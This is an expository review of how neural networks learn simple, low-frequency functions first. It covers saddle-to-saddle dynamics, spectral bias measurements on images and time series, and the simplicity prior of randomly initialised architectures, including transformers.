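Near the saddle, the slope is roughly proportional to the distance from it, so the weights grow exponentially, and smaller initial weights take longer to become noticeable. Each tenfold cut in θ₀ lengthens the plateau by about 2.3/λ. With θ₀ = 0.000001 instead of 0.001, the half-strength times in the table become 7.3, 13.8 and 61. The rise from 10% to 90% still takes 4.4/λ, so the jumps remain just as steep.

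When the network has fitted the strongest mode and the others are still close to zero, the slope almost vanishes again because the weights are near another saddle. This movement from one saddle to the next is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026), a linear network has to escape one saddle for each mode, which takes time proportional to 1/λ. The network can't get stuck permanently at a poor solution, because every local minimum of a linear network's loss is also a global minimum. A simplified, full-batch version of Muon avoids these saddles and learns the modes in parallel.

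### What depth changes

For L weight matrices, again aligned and balanced, Jacobs and Burkholz give

dθ/dt = Lθ^(2−2/L)(λ − θ).

With L = 1, this is the smooth approach of the one-layer model. With L = 2, it is the S-curve with its original factor of 2, so times are half those in the earlier table. Beyond two layers, the growth rate near zero falls off faster than θ itself, which makes the initial plateau much longer. For λ = 1, the times to half strength are:

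| Weight matrices | θ₀ = 0.001 | θ₀ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 99 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 500 |

Cutting the initial strength a thousandfold doubles the wait with two matrices but multiplies it by about 11 with three. Modes that start at equal strength are learned in the same order at either depth, because each one's growth rate still increases with λ, but the deeper network separates them more cleanly. Suppose one mode's λ is twice another's and both start at a strength of 0.000001. By the time the first mode is large, the second has grown about a thousandfold in a two-matrix network but about eightfold in a three-matrix network.

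These times assume the same learning rate at every depth. Saxe and colleagues calculated that the best stable learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/L, and that with this rate the number of training steps levels off as depth grows. They confirmed this by training linear networks of 3 to 100 layers (counting the input and output) on images of handwritten digits, starting from aligned weights with θ₀ = 0.001.

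### One unit at a time in other architectures

Networks with nonlinear activations have no such exact solution, but many also learn in stages. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a single explanation for any layer that sums the contributions of interchangeable units. At each stage, the network starts to behave as if it had one more unit, regardless of how many it actually has.

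In a fully connected network, the unit is a hidden neuron. An extra neuron raises the rank of a linear network's map by one, and gives a ReLU network's function another kink, a place where its slope changes. In a convolutional network, the unit is a small filter. In an attention layer, it is a head, one of several parallel mechanisms that combine information from different positions in the input. A function is simple here if the network needs few units to represent it, so the same function can be simple for one architecture and complex for another.

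Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any training data and any depth, wider networks have stationary points that compute the same functions as the stationary points of a narrow network. When a one-neuron network has reached its best fit, replacing the neuron with two copies that split its output weight leaves the function unchanged and the slope of the loss at zero. Repeating this shows that the best one-neuron function is also a stationary point of a hundred-neuron network, and under mild conditions it is a saddle.

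The other fact is that two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical for the rest of training. A wide network whose units have merged like this trains like a narrow one. The same holds under weaker conditions in ReLU networks, where two units' weights need only be positive multiples of each other, and in linear networks, where one unit's weights need only be a weighted sum of the others'. Together, the two facts mean that a path exists from each saddle to another with one more effective unit.

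It is less certain that gradient descent follows the path. For two-layer networks with small weights, Zhang and colleagues analyse approximate equations for how the weights grow from near zero, and find two mechanisms. One occurs in linear networks, where the strongest mode outgrows the rest in all the hidden units at once. If the weights start at scale ε, the components along the strongest mode reach order 1 while the rest are still about ε^(1−λ₂/λ₁), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest mode strengths.

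In simplified attention (without the usual softmax normalisation), the separation is between heads instead. Near zero, each head's size v grows roughly as dv/dt = v², so a small lead becomes a large one. If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the second has reached only 0.08 when the first reaches 1. The random initial values therefore determine which head grows first.

The researchers tested the two mechanisms' different predictions in simulations. Adding neurons to a linear network barely changed its loss curve, but adding heads to a simplified attention model shortened its plateaus, because the largest initial values were closer together. Giving all the modes equal strength removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model.

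The argument that the process repeats at later saddles is heuristic, although proofs that follow training from saddle to saddle exist for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own separate chain of weights. For deep networks, the claim about how the stages arise is a conjecture supported by simulations. There is also some evidence from real images. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell two handwritten digits apart. The loss dropped twice, each time as one singular value of the first layer's weights grew. The plateau between the drops was longer for 3 and 5, which look alike, than for 0 and 1.

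Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the early weights line up as they do in a linear network. But when tanh units have proportional weights, those weights do not stay proportional, and nothing then drives the network towards the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably don't show saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. The close match that Saxe and colleagues found for one tanh network therefore can't be assumed to hold for nonlinear networks in general.

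### Leaving the first saddle in deep nonlinear networks

Work from 2026 gives firmer results for deep nonlinear networks, but only for the first escape. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, study smooth activations that pass through zero with a positive slope, such as tanh. The first r layers start with weights of scale ε and the others with weights of scale 1. Up to constant factors, the time to leave the first plateau is

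1/Γ for r = 1,

ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,

ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r ≥ 3,

where Γ is the length of the vector of correlations between the output and each input. If ε is 0.01, the factors that multiply 1/Γ are 1, 4.6, 100 and 10,000 for r = 1 to 4. What matters is the number of layers with small weights, while the total depth affects only the constants. A deep linear network with every layer at scale ε has θ₀ = ε^L, and putting this into the L-layer equation gives the same powers of ε.

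Rawal and DeWeese also find that when a network has a single output, the different parts of the target grow together as the network leaves the saddle, rather than one by one, in proportions that the target and the input correlations fix in advance. This agrees with the linear case, where a network with one output needs only one effective unit and so has no intermediate saddles. The number of stages in learning therefore depends partly on the number of outputs.

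The result requires Γ to be positive, so the target must have some linear correlation with the inputs. Parity of two or more random bits has none, because knowing any single bit doesn't help predict the answer. The formula therefore gives no escape time for parity.

ReLU has a kink at zero, so it needs separate treatment. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove that the best direction for leaving the first saddle has nearly low-rank weights in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which is only a factor of 2 at layer 16. They suggest, but do not prove, that deep ReLU networks go on to visit further saddles.

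### Large weights, correlated inputs and smooth losses

The clear timing of the learning stages depends on small initial weights. As Zhang and colleagues increased the scale of random initial weights in simulations, the plateaus gradually shortened. At intermediate scales, the network still learned roughly from simple to complex. Large random weights generally remove the stages.

However, the shape of the loss curve doesn't reliably show which regime a network is in. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks from large, low-rank weights. When the rank was lower than the task required, the loss fell exponentially at first and showed plateaus only later. When the rank matched what the task required, the loss fell exponentially throughout, as it would in the kernel regime, even though the network ended with the low-rank weights typical of feature learning. Recomputing the kernel during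 training is a more direct test.

Real inputs are rarely whitened, but the case where they are uncorrelated and unequal in size is easy to handle. Suppose each training example contains exactly one of several patterns, and a given pattern occurs at rate p and has a correct response of strength w. The learned strength θ then follows dθ/dt = pθ(w − θ), so halving the occurrence rate doubles the learning time. A rare pattern with a strong response can start to grow as fast as a common pattern with a weak one.

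Correlated inputs cause more trouble, because the modes that grow first need not be parts of the final solution. Suppose the target is y = x₁, and a second input x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, where both inputs have variance 1. The target's correlations with x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0.8, so small weights on the two inputs grow in that ratio. The best fit in this direction is about 0.56x₁ + 0.45x₂. The network therefore learns to use x₂, which the target doesn't depend on, and has to unlearn it later. This correction is slow because the remaining error depends mostly on the difference between x₁ and x₂, which varies little in the data. Ranking modes by correlation strength predicts the early learning here, but not the final function.

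Even when a network learns in stages, its total loss may look smooth. In the worked example with λ = 2, 1 and 0.2, the weakest mode accounts for less than 1% of the initial loss, so its jump would hardly show on a plot. Jumps can also overlap. Suppose the modes have strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and all start at 0.000001. The first mode reaches 90% of its final strength before the second reaches 10%, and the second reaches 90% before the third reaches 10%, but the third is still rising when the fourth begins. From then on, several modes are always rising at once. The total loss falls roughly as 1/t, with no visible steps, although every mode follows its own S-curve. Stepwise learning of individual tokens might not be visible in a language model's average loss for the same reason.

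Detecting hidden stages requires tracking each mode separately. For a linear network, one computes uᵀW₂W₁v at each checkpoint, where v and u are the mode's input and output patterns. For their tanh network, Saxe and colleagues replaced W₂W₁ with the correlation matrix between the inputs and the network's current outputs. The same calculation works for any network whose outputs one can record, but it detects only the part of each pattern that correlates linearly with the inputs.

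## Measuring frequency bias

Researchers can measure frequency bias directly by recording a network's output at intervals during training, splitting it into Fourier components and noting when each component reaches its target. For a function of one variable, a discrete Fourier transform is enough. A full transform is impractical for an image classifier, so researchers use related measures instead, and they don't all define "frequency" in the same way.

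### Functions of one variable

Rahaman and colleagues used a sum of ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1 as their target,

y(z) = Σᵢ Aᵢ sin(2πkᵢz + φᵢ),

with frequencies kᵢ of 5, 10, …, 50 cycles and random phases φᵢ. A ReLU network with six layers of 256 units trained on 200 evenly spaced points for 80,000 steps of Adam. Every step used all the points, so that random batches could not disturb the order. Every 100 steps, the researchers computed the spectrum of the output and divided its magnitude at each kᵢ by the target amplitude Aᵢ. A value of 1 means that the network produces that wave at full strength. They averaged the results over ten runs with different phases.

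The network learned the low frequencies first, both when all the amplitudes were equal and when they rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. In the second case, the highest-frequency wave contributed 100 times as much to the initial squared error as the lowest-frequency wave, so a learner that removed the largest errors first would have learned the high frequencies first. The result fits the fixed-kernel account, in which learning time depends only logarithmically on amplitude.

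Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) reported the same order at almost the same time in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, and named it the frequency principle. The review *Spectral methods* (2026) credits both groups with the discovery. One of Xu and colleagues' target functions was sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x), rounded to the nearest multiple of 2 and sampled at 600 points between −10 and 10. The highest-frequency wave again had the largest amplitude, and a tanh network again learned it last. They saw the same order with ReLU, and with both plain gradient descent and Adam.

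Their measure was the relative error

Δ(k) = |ŷ(k) − ĥ(k)| / |ŷ(k)|,

where ŷ(k) and ĥ(k) are the Fourier coefficients of the target and the output. This is stricter than a ratio of magnitudes because a Fourier coefficient also records the position of the wave. An output wave of the right size but turned upside down has a magnitude ratio of 1 and a relative error of 2.

The order was hard to see when the initial weights were large. Xu and colleagues compared networks whose initial weights had standard deviations of 0.1 and 10. Both networks fitted the training points, but the output of the network with larger initial weights fluctuated strongly before training and still fluctuated between the training points afterwards, so it predicted new points badly. Measured frequency bias therefore depends on how the network is initialised.

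### Why ReLU networks contain little high-frequency content

The function that a ReLU network computes is piecewise linear. With one input, it is a chain of straight segments, and its high-frequency content comes from the kinks between them. Suppose the slope changes by sⱼ at the point xⱼ. Differentiating the function twice leaves a spike of size sⱼ at each kink and nothing elsewhere. Each differentiation multiplies the Fourier transform by iω, where ω is the angular frequency, so for a function that is zero outside some interval

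f̃(ω) = −(1/ω²) Σⱼ sⱼ exp(−iωxⱼ).

The Fourier magnitude at frequency ω can't exceed the total change in slope divided by ω². Doubling a wave's frequency at the same amplitude therefore takes four times the total change in slope, because the network needs twice as many kinks, each twice as sharp.

Rahaman and colleagues proved a general version for ReLU networks of any width and depth. With d inputs, the network's Fourier transform falls off as 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction, but it can fall as slowly as 1/k² in directions perpendicular to the boundaries between linear pieces. The constant in front is at most the number of pieces times the steepest slope, which is at most the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values.

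The theorem limits what a network with given weights can express. To explain the order of learning, one must add that the weights grow only gradually, so the large weights that high frequencies require arrive late. Rahaman and colleagues found that the largest singular value of each layer rose as the network fitted higher frequencies. They also trained networks on a single spike, whose spectrum is equally strong at every frequency, while capping the size of the weights. A tight cap kept the network from learning the high frequencies. Adding layers improved the fit at those frequencies much more than widening the layers did.

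This explanation gives upper bounds, so it is looser than the kernel calculation. For one input, it implies that the error at frequency k shrinks no faster than a constant divided by k, while the kernel eigenvalues on the circle give a rate of 1/k². It also assumes that the target is steeper than the untrained network, which is false when the initial weights are large.

In a separate test of the final function, Rahaman and colleagues trained the network to convergence on waves of equal amplitude with frequencies from 10 to 50, then moved its parameters a fixed distance in a random direction and measured how much of each wave survived. Averaged over 100 directions, the high frequencies deteriorated much more easily than the low ones. The researchers concluded that high frequencies depend on finely tuned parameters and therefore occupy a small volume of parameter space. The test covers only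 the neighbourhood of trained solutions, so it doesn't show how common high-frequency functions are among randomly drawn weights.

### From one variable to images

An image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST data set has 784 pixels, so even a grid with two brightness levels per pixel would have 2⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10²³⁶, too many to compute a full spectrum. The spectrum can instead be measured along a single direction. In 2019, Xu and colleagues projected each image onto the first principal component of the data, the direction in which the images vary most, and computed the error in the spectrum of the network's output relative to that of the labels along that line. Fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, both learned low frequencies first.

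A single direction could be unrepresentative, so they also split the labels by smoothing. The low-frequency part of an image's label is a weighted average of the labels of nearby images, with weights exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2δ), and the high-frequency part is the remainder. They split the network's outputs in the same way and computed a relative error for each part. Across the range of δ they examined, the low-frequency error fell much faster than the high-frequency error, including for VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network that was large for its time. This method covers all directions at once but distinguishes only two frequency bands.

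#### Adding waves to the labels

Rahaman and colleagues instead added a wave of known frequency to the training labels. They took two classes of digits, labelled 0 and 1, and added β sin(k‖x‖) to each label, where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector of pixel values. They then tracked the error on separate images with clean labels. If the wave is fast, this error falls while the network learns the digits and rises later as it learns the wave. If the wave is slow, the network learns it along with the digits, so the error never falls as low. The time when the error starts to rise thus indicates when the network learns frequency k.

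*Spectral Bias in Practice*, by Sara Fridovich-Keil, Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and Rebecca Roelofs, adapts the method to ten classes. The confidence that each training label assigns to the correct class oscillates with ‖x‖. The researchers measured the validation loss on clean labels minus the loss on labels with the same wave. This difference grows when the network starts to learn the wave, because the loss on the wavy labels keeps falling while the loss on the clean labels stalls.

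All six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 learned lower-frequency waves first. One began to fit a wave of frequency 0.04, or one cycle per 25 units of ‖x‖, at about epoch 150, and three others never fitted it in 250 epochs. In the two network families tested at several widths, wider networks learned a wave of frequency 0.039 sooner. The method requires training every network from scratch, so it can't be used to examine an existing model. It also alters the labels, so it can't cleanly isolate the effect of other changes to the training data.

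#### Projecting onto kernel eigenfunctions

The eigenvectors of a similarity kernel can substitute for sine waves. Rahaman and colleagues computed the Gaussian kernel between every pair of MNIST images and ranked its eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. For 50 evenly spaced points on a line, the eigenvectors of this kernel resemble sine waves of increasing frequency, so an eigenvector's rank can be used in place of frequency. Projecting the network's outputs onto the MNIST eigenvectors gives the network's spectrum.

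In one experiment, researchers added label noise that grew as n², where n is a pattern's rank under a chosen kernel, and tracked the network's spectrum during training. The spectrum matched that of the clean target at about iteration 200, when the error on clean labels was lowest, and the high-n noise appeared afterwards. This confirms that the error dips because the network learns the target before it fits the high-n noise. However, "frequency" here means rank under that kernel, and a different kernel, or the same kernel with a different width, could rank the patterns differently.

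#### Following paths between images

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also developed a measure that does not change the training labels. They blended one validation image gradually into another and recorded how far the predicted probabilities differed from their starting values at each step. Rapid changes along the path suggest high frequencies. They averaged over 200 image pairs from within each class and 200 from each of the 45 pairs of different classes, excluding any image pair in which the model misclassified either image.

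Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the learned function smoother by this measure and slowed the learning of planted waves, so the two methods gave consistent results. More training images also gave smoother functions, even though those networks trained for more steps. Mixup, which trains on blends of images, also made the function smoother at modest strength. Accuracy did not always rise with smoothness, since RandAugment, which distorts training images at random, improved accuracy more than Mixup while making the function slightly less smooth between images of the same class.

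The path measure also showed that, in ordinary training, the networks' functions began smooth and became less so, but low frequencies predominated again towards the end. Learning low frequencies early therefore doesn't imply that the function keeps getting rougher throughout training. The researchers did not explain the reversal.

Straight blends sample only a tiny part of the input space, and most of them don't look like natural photographs. Rahaman and colleagues had earlier searched for paths that didn't have to be straight, between CIFAR-10 images that a network assigned to the same class, including images altered to fool it. For every pair they tried, they found a path along which the predicted class never changed. The paths were only about 3% longer than straight lines. This suggests that isolated pockets of one class are rare, but a search for constant paths can't show how much the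 output varies along a typical path.

### Measuring one band of image detail at a time

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) criticise a later version of the path measure that adds up the changes in a model's raw score for a class. Doubling all of a model's scores would double the total without changing the shape of the function. A low total can therefore come from either a bias toward simple functions or small scores.

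Their alternative divides each image into coarse, medium and fine detail, which occupy the lowest 25%, the next 55% and the top 20% of the image-frequency range. They blend one band at a time from a second image into the first, leaving the rest of the first image intact. The sensitivity to each band is the change in score divided by the size of the change in that band. The final measure is the sensitivity to coarse detail divided by the sensitivity to fine detail, so any overall scaling of the scores cancels.

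Chang and colleagues applied this to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned a 50-layer version on CIFAR-10, using a parameter β to vary the smoothness of its activation functions. A β of 1 gives ordinary ReLU, and lower values give smoother functions. The older path measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, while the new ratio rose steadily.

| ResNet-50 version of CLIP | β = 1 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.7 |
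|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-to-fine sensitivity ratio | 1.59 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 2.39 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets (%) | 90.7 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 92.1 |
| Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | 79.7 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 78.6 |
| Accuracy under a gradient-based attack, PGD (%) | 41.2 | 40.7 | 28.1 | 26.6 |

The best setting depended on the task. A stronger preference for coarse detail went with better accuracy on ordinary and slightly shifted images, but much worse resistance to PGD, an attack that makes small changes to an image to cause an error. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps, the best average score came at β = 0.9. For the 50-layer model, the gain came entirely from familiar camera locations, where the score rose from 42.5 to 46.2. At unfamiliar locations, it fell slightly, from 27.4 to 27.0. Changing β affects more than the bias, so these correlations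 don't establish that the bias caused the differences.

Fine-tuning can also reverse the ranking of models. Before fine-tuning, the ratio of average sensitivities across five data sets is about 0.54 for a 101-layer CLIP model and 0.47 for the 50-layer one. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ratios are 0.57 and 1.59. The bands also describe image frequency, so the measure captures frequency bias only if reliance on coarse detail reflects a slowly varying function. Chang and colleagues assume that it does for natural images.

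### Evidence from time series and physics

Frequency bias is easier to measure in forecasting, because a time series has an ordinary spectrum. In *FreIE*, Sun, Ling and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks on sums of sine waves and again found that the networks learned low frequencies first. They then compared the errors of ten forecasting models on ETTh2, a standard benchmark, in the lowest 10% of frequencies, the next 40% and the top 50%. They report that error rises with frequency in every model except TimesNet. Their own figures show that FreTS is also an exception, with errors of 0.80, 0.23 and 1.51 in the three bands, and that error rises with frequency in the other eight.

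Some of these models, such as DLinear, have no activation functions, so the activation can't be the only cause. TimesNet had by far the lowest high-frequency error, at 0.05, yet three other models gave more accurate forecasts. Sun and colleagues think that TimesNet overfits the high frequencies. However, their benchmark measures error after training, so it doesn't show the order in which the models learned the frequencies. High frequencies in real series may also be harder to forecast because they contain more noise.

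Frequency bias also depends on how a model reads its input. Many forecasting models group consecutive values into patches before processing them. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* compares versions of one model, Chronos-Bolt, on signals with one slow and one fast wave. The model largely missed the fast wave with patches of 16 values but captured much more of it with patches of a single value. The paper proves that large patches let the model place slow and fast patterns in nearly separate internal subspaces. It then argues informally that the model favors slow patterns because they dominate most time series, so the attention layers align with them. On this account, part of the measured bias comes from the training data.

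An application in physics tests a consequence of the bias rather than the order of learning. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, trained small networks to reconstruct correlation functions, which describe how quantities at different points in a physical system are related. The training used only a symmetry condition, the function's behaviour near one end of an interval and its value at one point. Infinitely many functions satisfy these constraints, but the networks came within a few per cent of the known answers. ReLU gave rougher functions and worse matches than smooth activations. Polynomial fits with a penalty on the higher-order terms also worked in a few examples, which suggests that the results depend on a preference for smoothness that need not come from a neural network.

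### How a measurement can mislead

With too few sample points, a fast wave can be indistinguishable from a slow one, an effect called aliasing. The 200 points in Rahaman and colleagues' experiment distinguish frequencies up to 100, twice the highest in the target, but with only 64 points, frequency 50 would look the same as frequency 14. Patching can also create aliases if the patch length doesn't match the period of a repeating pattern.

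Raw amplitudes can make either high or low frequencies appear to be learned earlier than they are. If the network in the rising-amplitude experiment has learned all of the frequency-5 wave and a fifth of the frequency-50 wave, their amplitudes in the output are 0.1 and 0.2, so the frequency-50 wave appears to be ahead. In MNIST and CIFAR-10, low frequencies dominate the labels along the direction that Xu and colleagues examined, so a raw spectrum would make them appear to be learned early even if the learner had no bias. Dividing by the target amplitude corrects this but is unreliable where that amplitude is close to zero, so Xu and colleagues tracked only the peaks of the spectrum.

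Frequency also depends on the units of the input. Stretching the interval from 0 to 1 so that it runs from 0 to 10 turns a wave of 50 cycles per unit into one of 5 cycles per unit, although the data set contains the same information. According to formulas that Sun and colleagues take from earlier theory, learning rates for ReLU networks fall as a power of frequency at high frequencies, so stretching the input speeds up the learning of all high-frequency waves by about the same factor. For tanh networks, the rates fall much more steeply, so stretching also brings the learning times closer together. Comparisons between networks are therefore meaningful only if the inputs have the same scale.

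Fine detail in an image is different from rapid variation in the function a network learns. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) cites frequency bias to explain why an image generator produces too little fine texture. In a test with synthetic images made of one coarse and one fine pattern, a small network learned the coarse pattern quickly and never learned the fine one. But these patterns differ in image frequency, which matches the frequency of the learned function only if the network takes pixel positions as its input.

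Results about image detail also depend on where the frequency bands begin and end. Earlier studies found that high image frequencies can be more informative than low ones for CIFAR-10. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that those studies defined "high" broadly, and finds that both the lower and higher frequencies within the bottom half of the spectrum contribute.

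The shape of the data can make high frequencies easier to learn. Rahaman and colleagues placed their one-dimensional target on a flower-shaped curve in the plane, whose distance from the centre is

R(z) = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz),

where z runs from 0 to 1 around the curve and L is the number of petals. The network saw the two coordinates of each point and had to output a sum of waves in z with frequencies from 20 to 200. On a plain circle (L = 0) it showed the usual bias. As L increased, the bias weakened and the overall error fell faster. The same thing happened when the task was to classify points by whether a wave was above or below a threshold.

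A network can produce a fast wave along a curve from a function that varies slowly in the plane. For example, distance from the centre varies gently across the plane but rises and falls 20 times around a 20-petal flower. Two networks with different random starting weights both classified a wave of frequency 200 on this flower almost perfectly, yet disagreed over much of the plane away from the curve. A spectrum measured along the data can therefore contain high frequencies that the network never had to learn as rapid variation in its input.

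## Separating the architecture's share from the training procedure's share

A trained network's preferences come from both its architecture and its training, and measurements of the trained network alone can't separate the two. Researchers can study the architecture without training by drawing the weights at random, recording which function the network computes, and repeating this many times. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates P(f), its probability under the prior over functions. If simple functions turn up far more often than complex ones, the optimiser can't be the reason, because no optimiser has run. The result depends on the distribution of the random weights as well as on the architecture.

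### Recording a function and scoring its complexity

The test is easiest with Boolean functions, which map a string of bits to a single bit. The whole function can be written as a string by listing its output for every possible input in a fixed order. A function of three bits has eight possible inputs, so its string has eight characters.

| Function of three bits | Outputs for 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 | Average sensitivity |
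|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 00000000 | 0 |
| Copy the first bit | 00001111 | 1 |
| Majority | 00010111 | 1.5 |
| Parity | 01101001 | 3 |

A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of single-bit changes that alter its output. On the input 011, parity outputs 0 because the number of ones is even. Flipping any bit makes that number odd, so the sensitivity is 3. Majority outputs 1 on the same input. Flipping the first bit gives 111, which still has a majority of ones, but flipping either of the other bits changes the output, so the sensitivity is 2.

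Complexity can be measured by sensitivity or by Lempel–Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of the patterns in the output string. A repetitive string needs only a small dictionary, so its complexity, K, is low. K is a rough substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, and it depends on the order of the inputs. If the inputs were in random order, even "copy the first bit" would produce an irregular string.

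*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) raises the more basic problem that any prior can count as a simplicity bias. For any set of probabilities, there is a code that gives likely functions short descriptions. For example, a function with probability 1/1,024 would get a 10-bit description. The claim that random networks favour simple functions is therefore meaningful only if the measure of simplicity is chosen independently of the probabilities.

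### From random networks to trained ones

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured the Lempel–Ziv complexity of functions of seven bits. These functions have 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) of them. The researchers drew 100 million random parameter settings for a fully connected network with 10 layers of 40 units. Earlier work on ReLU networks had found that the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially with its complexity.

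Testing whether the prior's bias toward simple functions matters for training requires varying that bias. Changing the spread of the initial weights, σ_w, hardly affects the prior in networks with ReLU activations. With tanh activations, however, a large σ_w weakens the bias by putting the network in a chaotic regime, where successive layers amplify small differences between inputs.

A modest weakening of the bias toward simple functions has a large effect because there are many more complex functions than simple ones. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found something close to this at σ_w = 1. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^(−αK), with α below 1, the total probability at complexity K grows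 as 2^((1−α)K). With α = 0.8, a random network would be about 1,000 times as likely to compute a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 50. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but random networks mostly computed complex ones.

The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, using a variant of SGD, until they made no training errors. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked uniformly at random from these did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. When the target was simple, networks with σ_w = 1 predicted the unseen outputs much better than networks with σ_w = 8. The σ_w = 1 networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks learned more complex ones. Both did badly when the target was very complex.

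This comparison alone doesn't isolate the prior, because larger initial weights also change how training proceeds. Mingard and colleagues therefore used the prior to predict the outcome of training. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ending at complexity K, given m training examples, should be roughly proportional to

P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m,

where P(K) is the probability that a random network has complexity K, and ε(K) is the error rate of the functions at that complexity that are closest to the target. The second factor is the chance that such a function happens to fit all m examples. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with a probability of only about 0.001.

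This formula contains no optimiser, yet it reproduced the main features of what SGD found over 1,000 initialisations and training sets, for both values of σ_w and for targets of different complexity. This is the most direct evidence that the prior over functions carries through to trained networks. However, calculating ε(K) requires knowing the target, so the formula can explain results but not predict them for an unknown task. The comparison also groups functions by complexity, so SGD and the formula could agree on K while favouring different functions.

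Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the same prediction for images, but the trend was similar. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs generalised worse as σ_w or depth increased. The researchers offer the prior only as an explanation of why large networks generalise at all, and treat how to make a good network better as a separate question. They expect SGD to contribute biases of its own, particularly through feature learning.

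### Which components make random networks simple

The preference for simple functions isn't common to all neural networks. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random weights for many architectures with two continuous inputs and evaluated each network on a grid, which gives a greyscale picture of its function. They scored the pictures by compressibility, by polynomial order and by average Fourier frequency,

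C = Σₖ k·|f̃(k)| / Σₖ |f̃(k)|,

where |f̃(k)| is the strength of frequency k. A function with equal amounts of frequencies 1 and 9 scores 5. The three scores were closely correlated.

| Component | Complexity of the random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight scale tested |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activation | Rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| Layer normalisation | No longer depends on weight scale |
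| Residual (skip) connections | Very low for all activations, at any depth |
| Multiplying internal signals together | Higher, even with ReLU |
| More units per layer | Unchanged |

Multiplying the weights and biases of a ReLU layer by a positive constant c changes the size of its output but not its shape, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). The same scaling does change the shape of a tanh layer's output, since tanh(cz) approaches a step as c grows.

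Transformers, the attention-based architecture behind most language models, combine some components that favor simple outputs with others that favor complex ones. Teney and colleagues generated 100-token sequences from 1,000 untrained copies of the language model GPT-2, each with different random weights. The standard version produced fairly compressible sequences. Replacing its activation function with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex.

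The researchers also trained small networks on a task that is hard for standard architectures. The inputs were lists of integers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label alternate faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training data in every version, but they generalised only with the divisor 10. Some networks with other activations generalised on all three versions once the researchers tuned a multiplier α in front of the activation. The best multiplier was larger when the label alternated faster.

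The same multiplier, α, changed which feature a network relied on when images of digits included a coloured band that also predicted the label. A small α favoured the colour, and an intermediate one gave the best accuracy on the digits. Teney and colleagues attribute these effects to the architecture's preferred complexity. But α also scales the gradients, so it changes training as well as the prior. Some activations failed on the remainder task with any multiplier, so matching the target's complexity isn't enough.

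Earlier researchers had noticed that networks with more high-frequency content at the start also learn high frequencies better, and inferred that the starting function influences the final one. Teney and colleagues tested this more directly by starting an architecture that favours simple functions from unusual weights that compute a complex one. Training did not lead to a complex solution. They conclude that the architecture separately shapes the function computed at random initialisation and the function learned in training.

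### Transformers, sensitivity and noisy parity

For transformers, much of the evidence concerns sensitivity. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and Their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2023), Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues found that random transformers favour low-sensitivity functions more strongly than random LSTMs, an older architecture that reads its input one step at a time. Transformers also ended up with less sensitive functions after training. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin offer an explanation in *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), proving that transformers whose output depends on many input positions at once occupy isolated points in parameter space. Small changes to the weights destroy such a function, so it is hard to reach through random sampling or training.

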